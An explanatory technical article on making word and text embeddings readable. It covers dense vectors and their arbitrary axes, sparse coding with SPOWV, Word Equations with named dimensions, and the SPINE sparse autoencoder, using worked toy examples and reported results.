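# Sparse, rule-based and question-based text embeddings as readable alternatives to dense embeddings

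## Word vectors and what a readable dimension is

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or passage, so that items with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines, text classifiers and systems that fetch documents for a language model use embeddings to compare texts. In a dense embedding, the usual kind, nearly every number is non-zero and no single number has a meaning a person can name. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) looked at the dimensions (positions in the list) where the word "mathematics" has its largest values in a widely used set of dense vectors. The words with the largest values on one of these dimensions were "intelligence", "government", "foreign" and "security". On another they were "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses".

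Several families of methods aim to produce embeddings with readable dimensions, meaning that a person can say what each dimension stands for. Discussions of these methods often confuse being able to read a dimension with being able to follow the calculation that produced its value. For example, a dimension defined as "is this text about sport?" is readable even when the answer comes from a neural network whose workings nobody can trace.

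### Vectors from the company words keep

The simplest way to turn words into vectors is to count their neighbours. The Hyperspace Analogue to Language (1996) used a table with a row for each word and a column for each word that might occur near it. Each cell held the number of times the two occurred together. Each row is a vector, and every dimension has a name because every column belongs to a word. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) points out that very frequent words such as "the" and "and" dominate comparisons in such tables, although they carry little meaning. The tables are also enormous, since a vocabulary can contain hundreds of thousands of words. Later methods compress the same information into a few hundred dimensions, which no longer correspond to individual words.

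The best-known of them, word2vec, replaces counting with prediction. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced two versions, one that predicts a word from its surroundings and one, called skip-gram, that predicts the surroundings from the word. In skip-gram each word $w$ has two vectors: $v_w$ for its role as the word in the middle, and $v'_w$ for its role as a neighbour. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the probability that word $o$ occurs near word $w$ as

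$$p(o \mid w) = \frac{\exp(v'_o \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{u} \exp(v'_u \cdot v_w)}$$

where the dot is the dot product: multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes it too slow to compute at every step, so the practical version sets an easier task. For each pair of words that do occur together, training raises their dot product, and it lowers the dot product between the same word and a handful of words drawn at random (5 to 20 for small collections of text, 2 to 5 for large ones). Words that keep the same company are pulled towards the same neighbours and end up with similar vectors.

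GloVe goes back to the counts. Pennington and colleagues start from ratios of probabilities. In a collection of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. "Water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, came out close to 1. The ratio therefore separates ice from steam where the raw probabilities do not. To store such ratios in vectors, GloVe fits

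$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_k + b_i + \tilde{b}_k = \log X_{ik}$$

where $X_{ik}$ is the number of times word $k$ occurs near word $i$, $w_i$ and $\tilde{w}_k$ are their vectors, and the two $b$ terms absorb how common each word is. Training minimises the squared error, with less weight on rare pairs and none on pairs that never occur.

To compare two finished vectors, most applications use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

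$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Mikolov and colleagues report that, by this measure, the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to the vector for "Paris" than to that of any other word. The directions and distances between dense word vectors therefore hold a good deal of meaning, and only the individual numbers are hard to interpret.

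Word2vec and GloVe produce static word vectors, which means each word has one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, computes contextual embeddings instead. It starts with a vector for each word or piece of a word and passes these through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the rest of the text. "Dog" therefore gets a different vector in "a panda dog is running on the road" than in "a dog is trying to get bacon off his back", two sentences from the data in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). That paper found that a single fixed vector could account for, on average, under 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors in every layer of three models of that period (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2). To get one vector of fixed size for a whole passage,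 a model usually averages the vectors of the pieces or takes the maximum in each position, as *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes.

To read a dimension of static word vectors, a person can sort the whole vocabulary by that dimension and look at the top of the list. Contextual embeddings have no such finite list because a word's vector depends on its context, so the person has to sort occurrences or texts instead.

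### Why the axes of a dense embedding need not mean anything

Take three words in an invented embedding with two dimensions, and turn all three vectors clockwise by about 37 degrees.

| Word | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |
| dog | (3, 4) | (4.8, 1.4) |
| car | (−3, 4) | (0, 5) |

The cosine similarities are the same before and after the rotation: 0.96 for "cat" and "dog", 0.28 for "dog" and "car", and 0 for "cat" and "car". An application that relies on these similarities would therefore work the same with either column of vectors. The dimensions are easier for a person to interpret after the rotation, when one might call the first "animal" and the second "vehicle". Before it, "dog" and "car" share the same high value on the second dimension, and no name is obvious.

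Training is equally indifferent. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, observe that in word2vec and GloVe the word vectors $V$ and the context vectors $U$ enter the training objective only through their product $UV$. For any invertible matrix $C$,

$$(UC^{-1})(CV) = UV$$

so the transformed vectors $CV$ fit the text exactly as well as $V$. Rotations are only some of the transformations that $C$ can stand for. It may also stretch or skew the space, which does change the cosines. With 300 dimensions there are 90,000 free numbers in $C$, of which rotations use up 44,850. Carrington and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent superiority of one embedding over another may come from an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. A penalty on the size of the vectors can remove the stretching and skewing, but it leaves the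 rotations, and *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) likewise treats any orientation of the vectors as valid. Which orientation comes out depends on the random numbers that training starts from. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how stable such vectors are, describes runs of the same method on the same text that end in differently oriented spaces.

The point about comparison also applies to transformers, since cosine similarity is the same function whatever produced the vectors. The point about training depends on the objectives of word2vec and GloVe, so it would need a separate argument for transformers.

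If the orientation of the axes is arbitrary, the space can be rotated to make them easier to read. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that positive words may lie close together even though no single dimension stands for positive sentiment. It describes methods that rotate the space until each word or each dimension has only a few large values, which loses no information. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) compares two sets of axes for GloVe vectors. Principal component analysis picks the directions in which the vectors vary most, while independent component analysis (ICA) picks directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. On the ICA axes, the largest components of "ultraviolet" fall on dimensions that the paper labels chemistry, biology, space, spectrum and virology. The word's similarity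 to "spacecraft" is 0.260, of which the space dimension contributes 0.155. The principal-component axes give the same total, but no single dimension contributes as much. Axes chosen by a precise rule, such as principal components, can therefore still be hard to read.

*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) defines the readability of a dimension through the dot products between word vectors and proves that the average over all dimensions stays the same under every rotation. By this measure, a rotation can make some dimensions more readable only by making others less so. However, the paper chose its own measure partly because the usual scores, which are based on a dimension's top words, are hard to treat algebraically, and the average of those scores may change under rotation.

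### The case for few and positive values

Sparse methods go further than rotation and change what counts as a good vector. The argument for them starts from feature-norming studies, in which psychologists ask participants to list the properties of a word or concept. Subramanian and colleagues draw on several of these studies, in which participants typically listed a few characteristic properties for each word, with little overlap between words. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but wouldn't mention that it lacks the Statue of Liberty, or any of the countless other things it lacks. An embedding built on the same pattern would be sparse, with only a small share of its dimensions active (non-zero) for any one word. It would also be non-negative, so that its dimensions represent only properties that a thing has.

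Non-negativity also has an arithmetic justification, which is clearest in non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates a table $V$ without negative entries, such as the count of each word in each document, by the product $WH$ of two smaller tables, also without negative entries. Each column of $W$ is a group of words with weights, and $H$ gives the amount of each group in each document. Because no entry is negative, the method can only build a document by adding groups. Applied to an encyclopedia, it approximates the word counts of the article on the United States Constitution by adding a group that contains "supreme" and "court" to one that contains "president" and "congress". Principal component analysis permits subtraction, so one component may add words that another removes, and neither makes sense alone. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell brought the non-negative approach to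 word embeddings in 2012 and added sparsity.

Sparsity can also make the choice of axes part of what training has to get right. In the invented example, the absolute values in the three vectors add up to 21 before the rotation and 16.2 after it. Several sparse methods penalise this sum, so rotation changes the penalty, which is lower in the orientation where "cat" is (5, 0).

These findings do not guarantee that a learned sparse dimension will have a readable meaning. In feature-norming studies, people listed the features in words, but a learned dimension has no label, and the items it groups may have nothing nameable in common. People's habit of describing things briefly is a reason to expect sparse vectors to have readable dimensions, but only an experiment with readers can confirm that they do.

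### Degrees of readability

In the weakest sense, a dimension is readable if a person can label it after training. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) introduces a method, since known as SPOWV, that converts dense vectors into much longer ones that are more than 90% zeros. SPINE does something similar with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a hidden layer in which few units are active. Neither method names its dimensions. Instead, a person looks at the words that score highest on a dimension and proposes a label, which is called post hoc labelling. The top words on one SPOWV dimension include "fracture", "breathing", "wound", "tissue" and "relief", and "injury" is a fair guess at a label. Another dimension, with "stadium", "belt", "championship", "toll", "ride" and "coach", is harder to label. This difficulty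 is the reason for the word intrusion test, in which people try to spot a word that does not belong among a dimension's top words.

Other methods build their dimensions from specific words. The old tables of counts do this, as does the bag of words, which represents a text by the words that occur in it. Tsetlin machines, a family of rule-learning systems, learn clauses from data. A clause joins words with a logical AND, so "goal AND referee" is true of a text when both words occur in it. Each word is readable on its own, but the combination is learned in training, so a long clause can be easy to check against a text but hard to sum up in a phrase.

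A dimension is most readable when it is defined in advance as a question, because nobody then has to guess what it stands for. Opitz and colleagues describe a method by Benara and colleagues (2024) in which a large language model answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it expresses a command, and the answers form the vector.

A representation is "interpretable by construction" if its dimensions have a stated meaning before anyone inspects the result. The phrase suits methods based on questions or word counts, and partly suits those based on clauses. It suits SPINE poorly, because SPINE builds in sparsity and non-negativity rather than stated meanings, and Subramanian and colleagues call their notion of interpretability post hoc.

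The ranking changes if dimensions are judged by whether a person can follow the calculation. Anyone can check a word count by recounting, or check whether a clause is true once training has fixed the clause. Dimensions stated as questions rank low because their values come from a language model, or from a smaller network trained to reproduce the language model's answers. SPINE's step from dense to sparse vectors is short, but it starts from dense numbers that nobody can read.

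Readability alone is also easy to achieve. If every word has its own dimension, with a 1 there and zeros everywhere else, the word itself is a perfect name for that dimension. But any two different words then have a similarity of zero, however close their meanings, and Subramanian and colleagues expect such vectors to do much worse on downstream tasks, the practical tasks that use embeddings as input. The bag of words has a milder form of this defect because it cannot match a sentence with a paraphrase that uses different words.

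### What readable inputs give a classifier

Readable dimensions are of practical use because they help explain the decisions of models that take embeddings as input. A simple classifier, such as one that sorts reviews into positive and negative, multiplies each dimension of the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. Large positive weights push the decision toward one class, and large negative weights push it toward the other. Subramanian and colleagues argue that explaining a decision requires knowing what the heavily weighted dimensions stand for.

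In the invented three-word example, a classifier for animals can use the weights 1 and 0 after the turn, so its rule is "score high on the animal dimension". Before the turn, the weights 0.8 and 0.6 give each word the same score as after it (5 for "cat", 4.8 for "dog", 0 for "car"). That classifier is just as simple and accurate, but its weights can't be interpreted because they refer to dimensions without meaning. Faruqui and colleagues add that when features are readable, developers can trace errors to them and improve the system.

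Such an explanation covers only the step from the embedding to the decision. If a classifier labels a review negative because the dimension "does the writer complain?" has the value yes, the readable weights show how the classifier used that value, but explaining why the value was yes requires examining the calculation that produced the embedding.

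## Sparse coding of word vectors: SPOWV

Sparse coding rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of a few basis vectors from a shared set called the dictionary. A word's weights form its code, which serves as its new embedding, with one dimension for each basis vector. The technique came to word embeddings from image and signal processing. Researchers have since applied it to the internal representations of neural networks, the subject of *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025).

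An early version for words is non-negative sparse embedding, which Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) introduced in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. It works from statistics on which words occur together. If $x_i$ holds these statistics for word $i$, the method looks for a dictionary $D$ and codes $a_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left( \|x_i - D a_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 \right), \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

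and it caps the length of each basis vector at 1. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the absolute values in the code, known as the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Unlike non-negative matrix factorisation, this method allows negative numbers in the dictionary.

SPOWV, a method by Faruqui and colleagues, applies the same idea to dense vectors that have already been trained. It accepts word2vec, GloVe or any other word vectors as input and needs no additional text.

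### The objective

Suppose there are $V$ words with dense vectors of length $L$, and the sparse codes are to have length $K$, with $K$ larger than $L$. SPOWV minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{V} \left( \|x_i - D a_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 \right) + \tau \|D\|_2^2$$

over both the dictionary and the codes. Because there are more basis vectors than dense dimensions, the representation is overcomplete, and infinitely many codes can rebuild the same vector exactly. The L1 penalty decides between them, and it favours codes with few active dimensions.

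The last term, an L2 penalty on the dictionary, limits the length of the basis vectors. Without it, training could double every basis vector and halve every code, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the rebuilt vectors or adding any zeros to the codes. Faruqui and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.00001, which kept the basis vectors close to length 1.

Finding the codes is a convex problem when the dictionary is fixed, so any local minimum is also the best solution. Learning the dictionary and codes together is not convex. Two runs can therefore end with different dictionaries, and a dimension labelled in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

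### A worked example

Before their rotation, the three invented vectors from the previous section were (4, 3) for "cat", (3, 4) for "dog" and (−3, 4) for "car". This example uses three basis vectors, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and sets $\lambda = 1$. SPOWV would learn this dictionary of basis vectors, but it is fixed here to keep the arithmetic short.

The vector for "dog" equals both $3d_1 + 4d_2$, whose coefficients have absolute values that sum to 7, and $5d_3$, where the sum is only 5. Mixtures of the two have sums in between, so $5d_3$ has the smallest penalty of these codes. The penalty also makes the best coefficient slightly smaller than 5. At 4.5, the reconstruction error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, for a total of 4.75, compared with 5 for exact reconstruction.

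| Word | Dense vector | Sparse code | Vector rebuilt from the code | Non-negative code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 3) | (1.44, 0, 3.44) | (3.5, 2.75) | (1.44, 0, 3.44) |
| dog | (3, 4) | (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | (0, 0, 4.5) |
| car | (−3, 4) | (−2.5, 3.5, 0) | (−2.5, 3.5) | (0, 3.5, 0) |

In the codes, "dog" and "car" no longer share an active dimension, while "cat" and "dog" both use the third, which a reader might call "animal". However, none of the rebuilt vectors exactly matches its original.

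### Getting exact zeros

Gradient descent, the usual way to train such a model, moves each coefficient a small step at a time in the direction that lowers the objective. This works badly with the L1 penalty because the penalty's slope is $\lambda$ for positive coefficients and $-\lambda$ for negative ones, however close they are to zero. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the step size is 0.1 and only the penalty acts on a coefficient of 0.03. The first step takes it to −0.07, the second takes it back to 0.03, and it keeps alternating between the two. Smaller steps bring it closer to zero, but it lands exactly on zero only by coincidence. Faruqui and colleagues note that such updates fail to produce sparse solutions in bounded time.

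They use regularised dual averaging instead, which keeps a running average of the slopes. Let $\bar g_j$ be the average, over the $t$ steps so far, of the slope of the reconstruction error with respect to coefficient $a_j$, with the penalties left out. The new value of the coefficient is

$$a_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |\bar g_j| \le \lambda \\ -\operatorname{sign}(\bar g_j)\,\dfrac{\eta t}{\sqrt{G_j}}\,\big(|\bar g_j| - \lambda\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

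where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G_j$ is the sum of the squared slopes so far, which damps coefficients with a history of large slopes. The average slope measures how much a coefficient would help the reconstruction, and $\lambda$ is the least it must help to be worth using. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an average slope of −0.3 gives exactly zero, and an average slope of −0.8 gives a positive coefficient in proportion to the excess of 0.3. The code for "dog" in the worked example satisfies the same condition. The slopes for its first two coefficients are −0.6 and −0.8, both smaller in size than the $\lambda$ of 1, so both coefficients stay at zero.

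### Positive codes and binary codes

For non-negative codes, the update also sets a coefficient to zero, the nearest permitted value, if the formula gives a negative number.

Faruqui and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the dictionary must be non-negative. They write that they constrain only the codes, but their formula also constrains the dictionary, even in the published version. The text is probably right, because dense word vectors contain many negative numbers, and adding non-negative basis vectors with non-negative weights can't produce them. In the worked example, the non-negative code for "car" reconstructs the vector as (0, 3.5), losing the −3. A learned dictionary could fix this by adding the basis vector (−1, 0), but a non-negative dictionary couldn't include it. The update rule also matches the text, since it removes negative values only from the codes.

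Faruqui and colleagues also wanted binary codes, in which a word either has a property or lacks it, like the hand-made features that language software had long used. Finding the best binary codes directly is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time. With 100,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the problem has about 100 million variables. As a shortcut, they computed the non-negative codes and replaced every non-zero value with 1. In the example, "cat" becomes (1, 0, 1), "dog" (0, 0, 1) and "car" (0, 1, 0).

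These may not be the best binary codes, and the shortcut gives a weak property the same value as a strong one. Similar words still cluster together. Faruqui and colleagues sorted the binary GloVe codes into 100 clusters and picked some at random. The most frequent words in one were "dress", "shirt", "ivory", "shirts" and "pants", and another consisted of years from the 1960s and 1970s.

### Settings and results

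Faruqui and colleagues started from four sets of dense vectors: GloVe, skip-gram, Global Context, which takes whole documents into account, and a set trained on several languages. For each set, they tried three values of $\lambda$ and two code lengths, 10 and 20 times the input length. They kept the combination that did best on the WS-353 word-similarity test, provided that at least 90% of the values were zeros. The GloVe vectors went from 300 dimensions to 3,000, with 91% zeros.

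The evaluation used seven other tasks. SimLex-999 compares the cosine similarities of word pairs with people's ratings. The other six tasks each train a simple classifier on the vectors: one classifies film reviews by sentiment, one classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, three distinguish between two related newsgroups (such as baseball and hockey), and one decides how the words in a three-word phrase group together. The table gives the average over the seven tasks, with the SimLex correlation multiplied by 100. The number of active dimensions per word is calculated from the total number of dimensions and the share of zeros.

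| Input vectors | Length, dense to sparse | Zeros | Active dimensions per word | Dense score | Sparse score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 to 3,000 | 91% | 270 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip-gram | 300 to 3,000 | 92% | 240 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global Context | 50 to 500 | 98% | 10 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 to 960 | 93% | 67 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

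Across all inputs and tasks, the sparse codes scored on average 4.2 points higher than the vectors they came from, and the binary codes 4.8 points higher. The sparse codes scored higher on every classification task with every input. Their only lower scores were on SimLex, where the skip-gram score fell from 43.6 to 41.7 and the multilingual score from 28.7 to 28.1. All the "sparse" scores are for codes with both negative and positive values. Faruqui and colleagues report no scores for the non-negative codes before binarisation, and they also used the signed codes when they asked people to read the dimensions. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether restricting the codes to positive values helps.

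It may seem odd that a code computed from a dense vector, with some loss, can outperform it. The code contains no new information about the word, but it can make the existing information easier for a simple classifier to use. A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives the dense vector $x$ the score $w \cdot x$. Since $x$ is approximately $Da$,

$$w \cdot x \approx w \cdot (Da) = (D^{\top} w) \cdot a$$

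so a classifier on the sparse code can imitate any linear classifier on the dense vector, up to the reconstruction error. It also has many more weights to adjust, 3,000 instead of 300 in the case of GloVe. SimLex involves no training, which may be why the advantage disappears there. The largest gains went to the two inputs with only about 50 dimensions, where extra weights would help most.

Two further experiments support this reading. Faruqui and colleagues varied the length of the GloVe codes and found that the average score rose until the codes were ten times as long as the input, then began to fall. They also tried two transformations that keep the original length. The first replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0, and it lowered the average over the four inputs from 71.0 to 69.0. The second keeps only the large values, as 1 or −1, and scored 69.8. Simplifying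 the numbers therefore did not help by itself. However, none of the experiments included a longer dense embedding, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from sparsity and how much from length.

### How sparse the codes are

A code with a high share of zeros can still leave a lot to read. To describe a word from its sparse GloVe code, a reader would have to examine about 270 active dimensions, almost as many as the 300 in the dense vector and far more than the few properties that people list in feature-norming studies.

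Sparsity also varies widely between words, which the average does not show. The Global Context codes have 500 dimensions, and the average word has about ten active ones. Yet Faruqui and colleagues report that "dog", "horse" and "fish" have 102 active dimensions in common. Their figure of these codes suggests that this number is not a misprint. It sorts the dimensions by their average value over the three animals, and the order of the labels implies that 214 of the 500 averages are nonzero. These three words are evidently much less sparse than most.

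One possible cause is that $\lambda$ is the same for every word, while dense vectors differ in length. In the worked example, a word at (0.3, 0.4), a tenth of the way to "dog", would get an all-zero code because no basis vector reduces its reconstruction error by enough to offset the penalty. Longer vectors have more error to remove, so they tend to activate more dimensions. If the vectors of familiar words are longer than average, the words readers are most likely to look up will have the longest descriptions.

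### Naming the axes: Word Equations

SPOWV leaves its dimensions without names because its basis vectors can point anywhere in the dense space. Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, removed this freedom. Each basis vector is the dense vector of an actual word, so each dimension has that word as its label from the start. The method finds the code $a$ of a dense vector $x$ by minimising

$$\|x - B a\|_2^2 + \alpha \|a\|_1$$

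where the columns of $B$ are the chosen word vectors and $\alpha$ does the work of $\lambda$. Since $B$ is fixed, only the codes remain to be found and the problem is convex.

Templeton used 300-dimensional FastText vectors, another kind of static word vector, for the 30,000 most frequent words. About 11,000 candidates remained after removing capitalised words, words missing from a standard vocabulary, and everything except nouns, verbs and adjectives. A program then picked 3,000 of these one at a time, preferring words that were similar to many others but not already well covered by earlier choices.

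In early trials, grammatical information such as tense and number spread over all the dimensions and mixed with meaning. Templeton therefore added 11 grammatical basis vectors. The one for nouns, for example, starts as the average of all noun vectors, and the one for plurals starts as the average difference between plural and singular forms. The program makes these 11 vectors perpendicular to one another and subtracts their components from the 3,000 word vectors. To encode a word, it computes the grammatical values with dot products, then applies sparse coding to the remainder.

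The result is a kind of equation for each word. The equation for "carbon" begins with 0.79 × "nitrogen" and 0.3 × "fossil", followed by smaller amounts of "wood", "global", "atoms", "aluminum", "greenhouse", "forestry" and "sink". All 11 grammatical dimensions are active too, so these nine words make up less than half of the equation. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, the average word had 20 active dimensions. A person can read such a code in full, unlike SPOWV's codes for GloVe.

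The names reduce classification accuracy little or not at all. Templeton trained simple classifiers on IMDB film reviews and on the question-sorting task that Faruqui and colleagues had used, and ran SPOWV on the same FastText vectors for comparison. In the table, "Rebuilt" refers to the dense vectors that the codes of Word Equations add up to, and the last column gives the share of word analogies (like the one with "Madrid" and "Paris") solved correctly.

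| Vectors | Active dimensions | Film reviews | Questions | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 300 | 85.35% | 84.2% | 88% |
| SPOWV | 136 | 85.54% | 84.4% | 65% |
| Word Equations, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 127 | 87.51% | 86.2% | 50% |
| Rebuilt, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 300 | 85.08% | 81.4% | 83% |
| Word Equations, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 20 | 86.46% | 84.0% | 20% |
| Rebuilt, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 300 | 83.00% | 75.8% | 33% |

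The sparse codes in Word Equations did better in classification than the vectors rebuilt from them. This supports the view that sparse codes help simple classifiers through their form rather than through extra information. In the same paper, SPOWV's advantage over dense vectors almost disappeared. It gained 0.2 points over FastText on the question task, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had reported gains of 5.3 points over GloVe and 3.4 over skip-gram. The size of the gain evidently depends on the input vectors and the set-up.

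Sparse coding greatly reduced accuracy on the analogies. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the rebuilt vectors still solved 83%, so most of the necessary information survived, but accuracy fell to 50% when the codes themselves were compared by cosine similarity. A likely reason is that the axes overlap in meaning. For example, the code for "backers" has separate entries for "businessman" and "businessmen", which cosine similarity treats as unrelated. If one word's code used the first and another's used the second, the two words would look less alike than they are. Templeton acknowledges that sparse coding can give very different codes to similar dense vectors. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, the reconstruction is poor, and even the rebuilt vectors solved only a third of the analogies.

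The labels help people somewhat. In a word intrusion test, accuracy was 80% without the label and 84% with it. The labels also make a classifier's weights easy to read. For film reviews, the heaviest weights fell on the dimensions labelled "dreadful", "horrible", "fabulous" and "dull", with the expected signs.

Further down the list, however, the dimension "shall" counted in favour of a positive review. The words with the highest values on it were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", which suggests that it represented a formal tone. In the question task, "wonder" had the largest weight against the answer being a person, and Templeton found that this dimension represented words such as "how" and "why" but not "who". Both labels correctly identified the vectors the dimensions came from, but a person still had to inspect the top words to see what the dimensions represented.

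Some terms in the equations are also hard to interpret. The equation for "autistic" contains −0.25 × "papal", for no apparent reason. The equation for "carbon" has a negative value on the noun dimension and a positive one on the adjective dimension, although "carbon" is a noun. The step that makes the grammatical vectors perpendicular may be the cause. It changes all of them but the first, so a vector labelled "noun" is no longer the average of the nouns.

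## A sparse autoencoder for word vectors: SPINE

SPINE, short for sparse interpretable neural embeddings, learns a function that computes each word's code in one pass, whereas SPOWV solves a small optimisation problem for every word. Subramanian and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each dense vector from a longer code in its hidden layer. After training, these codes serve as the new embeddings, with one dimension for each hidden unit. Like SPOWV, SPINE starts from pretrained word2vec or GloVe vectors and needs no additional text.

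### The network

For a dense vector $x$, the network computes a code $z$ and a rebuilt vector $\tilde{x}$:

$$z = f(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \tilde{x} = W_o z + b_o$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each hidden unit multiplies the 300 numbers in $x$ by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through the function $f$. The second equation is the decoder, which doesn't apply such a function. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_o$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_o$ by gradient descent.

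The function $f$ is a ReLU capped at 1:

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le 0 \\ t & \text{if } 0 < t < 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } t \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

Subramanian and colleagues chose it by elimination. They wanted activations that are never negative, which ruled out many functions but left the sigmoid and the ordinary ReLU. The sigmoid's outputs lie between 0 and 1 but are never exactly 0, so its codes wouldn't be sparse. The ordinary ReLU does give exact zeros, but it has no upper limit, which makes it hard to say whether an activation of 3 is strong or weak.

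The capped ReLU also avoids a problem SPOWV has with gradient descent, which almost never sets a coefficient to exactly zero. In SPINE, a unit's activation is exactly zero whenever its weighted sum is zero or negative, so training only has to push the sum below zero.

During training, the network receives each dense vector with random noise added to every number and must rebuild the clean vector. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.4 for GloVe and 0.2 for word2vec. This setup, called a denoising autoencoder, is meant to make the codes less sensitive to small changes in the input. With noise, the codes were 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

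A network with two hidden units can encode the three invented words from the previous sections. The first unit computes $f(x_1/3)$ and the second computes $f(-x_1/3)$, where $x_1$ is the first number in the dense vector. The decoder multiplies (3.5, 3.5) by the first unit's activation and (−3, 4) by the second unit's activation, then adds the results.

| Word | Dense vector | Sums before the cap | Code | Rebuilt vector |
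|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 3) | (1.33, −1.33) | (1, 0) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| dog | (3, 4) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| car | (−3, 4) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−3, 4) |

The dimensions are easy to label "animal" and "vehicle", but "cat" and "dog" now have identical codes, and the network would need more units to tell them apart.

### Three losses

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = RL + \lambda_1\, ASL + \lambda_2\, PSL$$

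Subramanian and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1. The reconstruction loss $RL$ is the squared distance between each dense vector and its rebuilt version, averaged over the $V$ words in the training set:

$$RL = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{i=1}^{V} \|x_i - \tilde{x}_i\|_2^2$$

The average sparsity loss $ASL$ keeps each hidden unit from being active for too many words. If $\rho_h$ is the average activation of unit $h$ over all the words and $\rho^*$ is the target, then

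$$ASL = \sum_h \big(\max(0,\ \rho_h - \rho^*)\big)^2$$

The formula adapts one from Andrew Ng's lecture notes on sparse autoencoders (2011), but it penalises a unit only when its average activation is above the target, whereas Ng's also penalises averages below it. With SPINE's target of 0.15, a unit that met the target exactly and had only activations of 0 or 1 would be on for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words. The limit is soft, since a unit with an average of 0.25 adds only 0.01 to the loss.

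A unit's average activation can be low even if none of its activations are zero. Suppose the target is 0.5 and a unit has an activation of 0.5 for each of four words. Its average sparsity loss is zero, as it would be for activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, but only the second set of activations distinguishes some of the words from others. Makhzani and Frey (2013) had already noted in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* that a penalty on averages doesn't guarantee a sparse code for each input.

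The partial sparsity loss $PSL$ separates the two cases. It adds up $z(1-z)$ over every activation:

$$PSL = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{i=1}^{V} \sum_h z_{ih}\,(1 - z_{ih})$$

where $z_{ih}$ is the activation of unit $h$ for word $i$. Each activation of 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the unit that is always at 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 after averaging over the four words. For activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, every product is zero and so is the loss. The formula also explains why the activations need a cap. Without one, an activation of 3 would contribute 3 × (−2) = −6, and training could lower the loss without limit by making activations larger.

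The slope of $z(1-z)$ is $1-2z$, so the loss pushes activations below 0.5 towards 0 and activations above 0.5 towards 1. Subramanian and colleagues criticise an earlier set of vectors with yes-or-no dimensions for not showing how strongly a word belongs to a dimension. They present SPINE's ability to show different degrees as an advantage, but the partial sparsity loss penalises intermediate degrees.

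Even together, the two sparsity losses don't guarantee that every word has few active dimensions. With a target of 0.5, two units and two words, the codes (1, 1) and (0, 0) have no sparsity loss, although one word uses every dimension and the other uses none. Only the reconstruction loss discourages such codes, because two units that always agree carry no more information than one. Makhzani and Frey's network guarantees sparsity for each input by keeping only the $k$ largest hidden values and setting the rest to zero. The SPINE paper also calls its network a k-sparse autoencoder, but it has no fixed $k$, and the number of active dimensions can differ from word to word.

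### Tuning for coherence

The GloVe vectors came from 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news text, and the word2vec vectors from about 100 billion words of Google News. Subramanian and colleagues took the 17,000 most frequent words, trained on 15,000 and used the other 2,000 to choose the settings, including the noise level, the sparsity target and the number of hidden units. They chose 1,000 hidden units, so each vector of 300 numbers becomes a code of 1,000 numbers.

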